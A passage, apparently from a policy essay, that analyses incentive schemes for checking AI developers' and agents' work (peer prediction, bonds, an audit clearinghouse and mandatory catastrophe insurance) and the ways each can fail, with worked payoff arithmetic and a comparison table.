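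The calculation fails if the other checkers are dishonest. Two checkers who agree to report "fault" every time collect 300 each per item. If both always report "pass" without checking, neither gains by starting to check alone, because the other would contradict every fault the first one reported. The design in *It Takes Two* can withstand some collusion, and works best against it when payments are modest and honesty is clearly more profitable than cheating.

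The payer also has to know how common faults are. In the example, honest checking would lose money if faults were much rarer than 5 percent. *It Takes Two* therefore combines peer prediction with planted errors, whose frequency the payer controls.

Even honest checkers may keep an unusual discovery to themselves. With the payments above, reporting a fault is worthwhile only if the other checker has more than a 1 in 16 chance of reporting it too. If the penalty for a lone report were 300 instead of 20, the chance would have to be more than 1 in 2. Peer prediction can also reward a shared mistake. Two AI checkers built from the same model may overlook the same fault, and the payer would see only that they agree.

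### Bonds

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a system of bonds for work done by AI agents. A bond is money that people deposit and lose if they turn out to be wrong. Whoever does a task deposits a bond, and anyone may challenge the result within a set period. A verifier decides the dispute and also risks a bond, because others can challenge the ruling. A successful challenger receives the worker's bond. Challengers may also have to deposit a bond, which they lose if the challenge fails.

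If the challenger thinks a result has a probability P of being wrong, the average gain from challenging it is

P × worker's bond − cost of showing the error − (1 − P) × challenger's bond

Suppose the worker's bond is 1,000 and it costs 50 to show an error. Without a challenger's bond, a challenge pays whenever its chance of success is above 5 percent. With a challenger's bond of 200, that chance has to be above about 21 percent. The challenger's bond discourages weak challenges, including those filed just to prolong a dispute.

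But the bond also discourages people with good cases and little money. A challenge with a 60 percent chance of success is worth an average of 470 in this example, yet someone with savings of 150 cannot make it. Someone with 260 could, but would have a 40 percent chance of being left with 10. A large company could make a hundred such challenges and rely on the average. A bond large enough to deter an AI developer's competitors from frivolously challenging its safety claims would probably also prevent a user from disputing one.

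The payer could lower the bond for people with little money. It could also return the bond when a reasonable challenge fails, though someone would then have to judge which challenges are reasonable. Outside investors could pay the bond for a share of the winnings, but they would choose the cases with the largest prizes.

Shi and Joo, who work for the company behind the protocol, conclude that cheating in it is irrational. Their argument assumes that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at a finite cost. It also assumes that the probability a challenger assigns to a result being wrong equals the worker's probability of being caught. If nearly all workers are honest, challengers have little reason to check, so the rare cheater is unlikely to be caught. They acknowledge that people may ignore obscure tasks, and suggest paying some challengers to investigate regardless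 of profit, which would mean the system no longer relies on bonds alone.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

Someone also has to choose the auditor. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposed a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Developers could opt in to a fee system that would help fund the auditors. An auditor would then not need to please a particular developer to get the next job, much as in Gujarat.

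The Tech Policy Press plan for a common fund would have an independent non-profit manage the money, which could ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. The fund would also need criteria for who counts as an independent assessor, such as a record of red-teaming and good security.

Opt-in fees are a weakness because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out, and one that receives a bad report may leave. If five developers paid equal fees, losing one would cost the clearinghouse a fifth of its fee income, so the clearinghouse might become lenient. Compulsory fees would remove this danger, but Congress would have to impose them.

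Auditors who are sure of work could become careless, as with the plan to assign credit raters. The clearinghouse could repeat some audits or give more work to accurate auditors, but both require a way to tell a good audit from a bad one. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that no settled science exists for assessing the most advanced models. Models soon reach the top scores on standard tests, results are often published without their uncertainty, and a certificate can be out of date once the system changes. The Council also wants the work of defining "safe" to be funded only from outside the industry, so developers' fees could pay for audits but not for the standards behind them.

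Supporters of licensed verifiers, including Fathom in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, prefer a competitive market. Unlike a clearinghouse that assigned work at random, competition could reward better methods. But if developers choose the verifier, it also brings back the danger of leniency.

Even an independent auditor is of little use if the law requires them to check the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

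### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers that developers choose and pay, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. The developer would still pay the insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay for the resulting accidents.

The insurer's interest in safety depends on how much it could lose. Suppose an inspection costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 to 1.5 percent. An insurer that would have to pay $2 billion saves an average of $10 million a year, so the inspection is worthwhile. If the policy paid at most $100 million, the saving would be only $500,000 and the insurer would skip the inspection.

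*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends requiring only the few most advanced developers to insure against specified catastrophic risks, with coverage of about $2 billion or more. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would share the parent's wish to take risks. Trout expects a broad requirement with low limits to achieve little, since insurers would exclude catastrophes or wait to learn the right price from losses. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

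There is a precedent in nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets its prices partly by what the inspections find. For AI, Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Members would have a reason to watch one another because they would share the losses. They might also share an interest in low standards, so Trout proposes threatening to make the insurance industry provide the cover if developers do not cooperate.

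Insurers may refuse to sell such policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer coverage of a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of that amount, but expects the market to fail well before coverage reaches $2 billion. Insurers are already retreating from smaller AI risks, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through ordinary business liability policies. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

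An insurer's losses also stop at the policy limit. If a disaster caused $100 billion of damage, an insurer with a $2 billion limit would pay for only 2 percent of it. Trout (2024) proposes a government scheme for disasters that private insurers cannot cover, but concedes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

Pricing the risk is also difficult. Trout's review of past cases finds that insurers handle rare dangers fairly well once they know to look for them, but have suffered ruinous losses from dangers nobody had considered, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers'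 security. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers need independent verifiers before they can judge catastrophic AI risks. Evaluators would then still be needed, but insurers could hire them, and would want accurate reports more than flattering ones because their own money would be at stake.

Insurers can also reduce what they pay without preventing harm. Where a company is liable only if it was careless, courts often compare its conduct with that of the rest of the industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry may therefore want standards to stay low. Trout recommends strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm even if it wasn't careless.

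After a disaster, an insurer could profit from prolonging the dispute over who should pay. If it earned 5 percent a year on $2 billion it had not yet paid out, it would gain $100 million before legal costs from each year of delay. A court could remove this gain by adding interest to the award.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Interest it creates | Information it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
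| Flat fee | Finishing quickly | Whether the case has ended | Premature closure |
| Settlement bonus, returned if the answer is wrong | An early answer that will survive review | Which answers were wrong | Hasty answers if few errors come to light |
| Equal margins | None in the choice of remedy | The expert's costs and the work done | Unknown costs, idle capacity, no reward for honesty |
| Reward per real fault | Finding faults, as long as enough remain | Whether each report is valid | Checking stops when faults become rare; false reports |
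| Planted errors | Checking even when all real work is sound | Which items contain planted errors | Checkers recognise the planted errors or miss other kinds |
| Peer prediction | Reporting what an honest colleague would report | Several independent reports and the usual rate of faults | Collusion, shared mistakes, silence about unusual faults |
| Bonds | Making only claims that are likely to hold up | A reliable final ruling | People with little money cannot challenge; few look for rare errors |
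| Clearinghouse | Less need to please the developer | The quality of past audits | Developers opt out; auditors do the minimum |
| Mandatory insurance | Preventing losses up to the policy limit | The size of the risk and the customer's safeguards | No cover for the largest disasters; disputes over claims |
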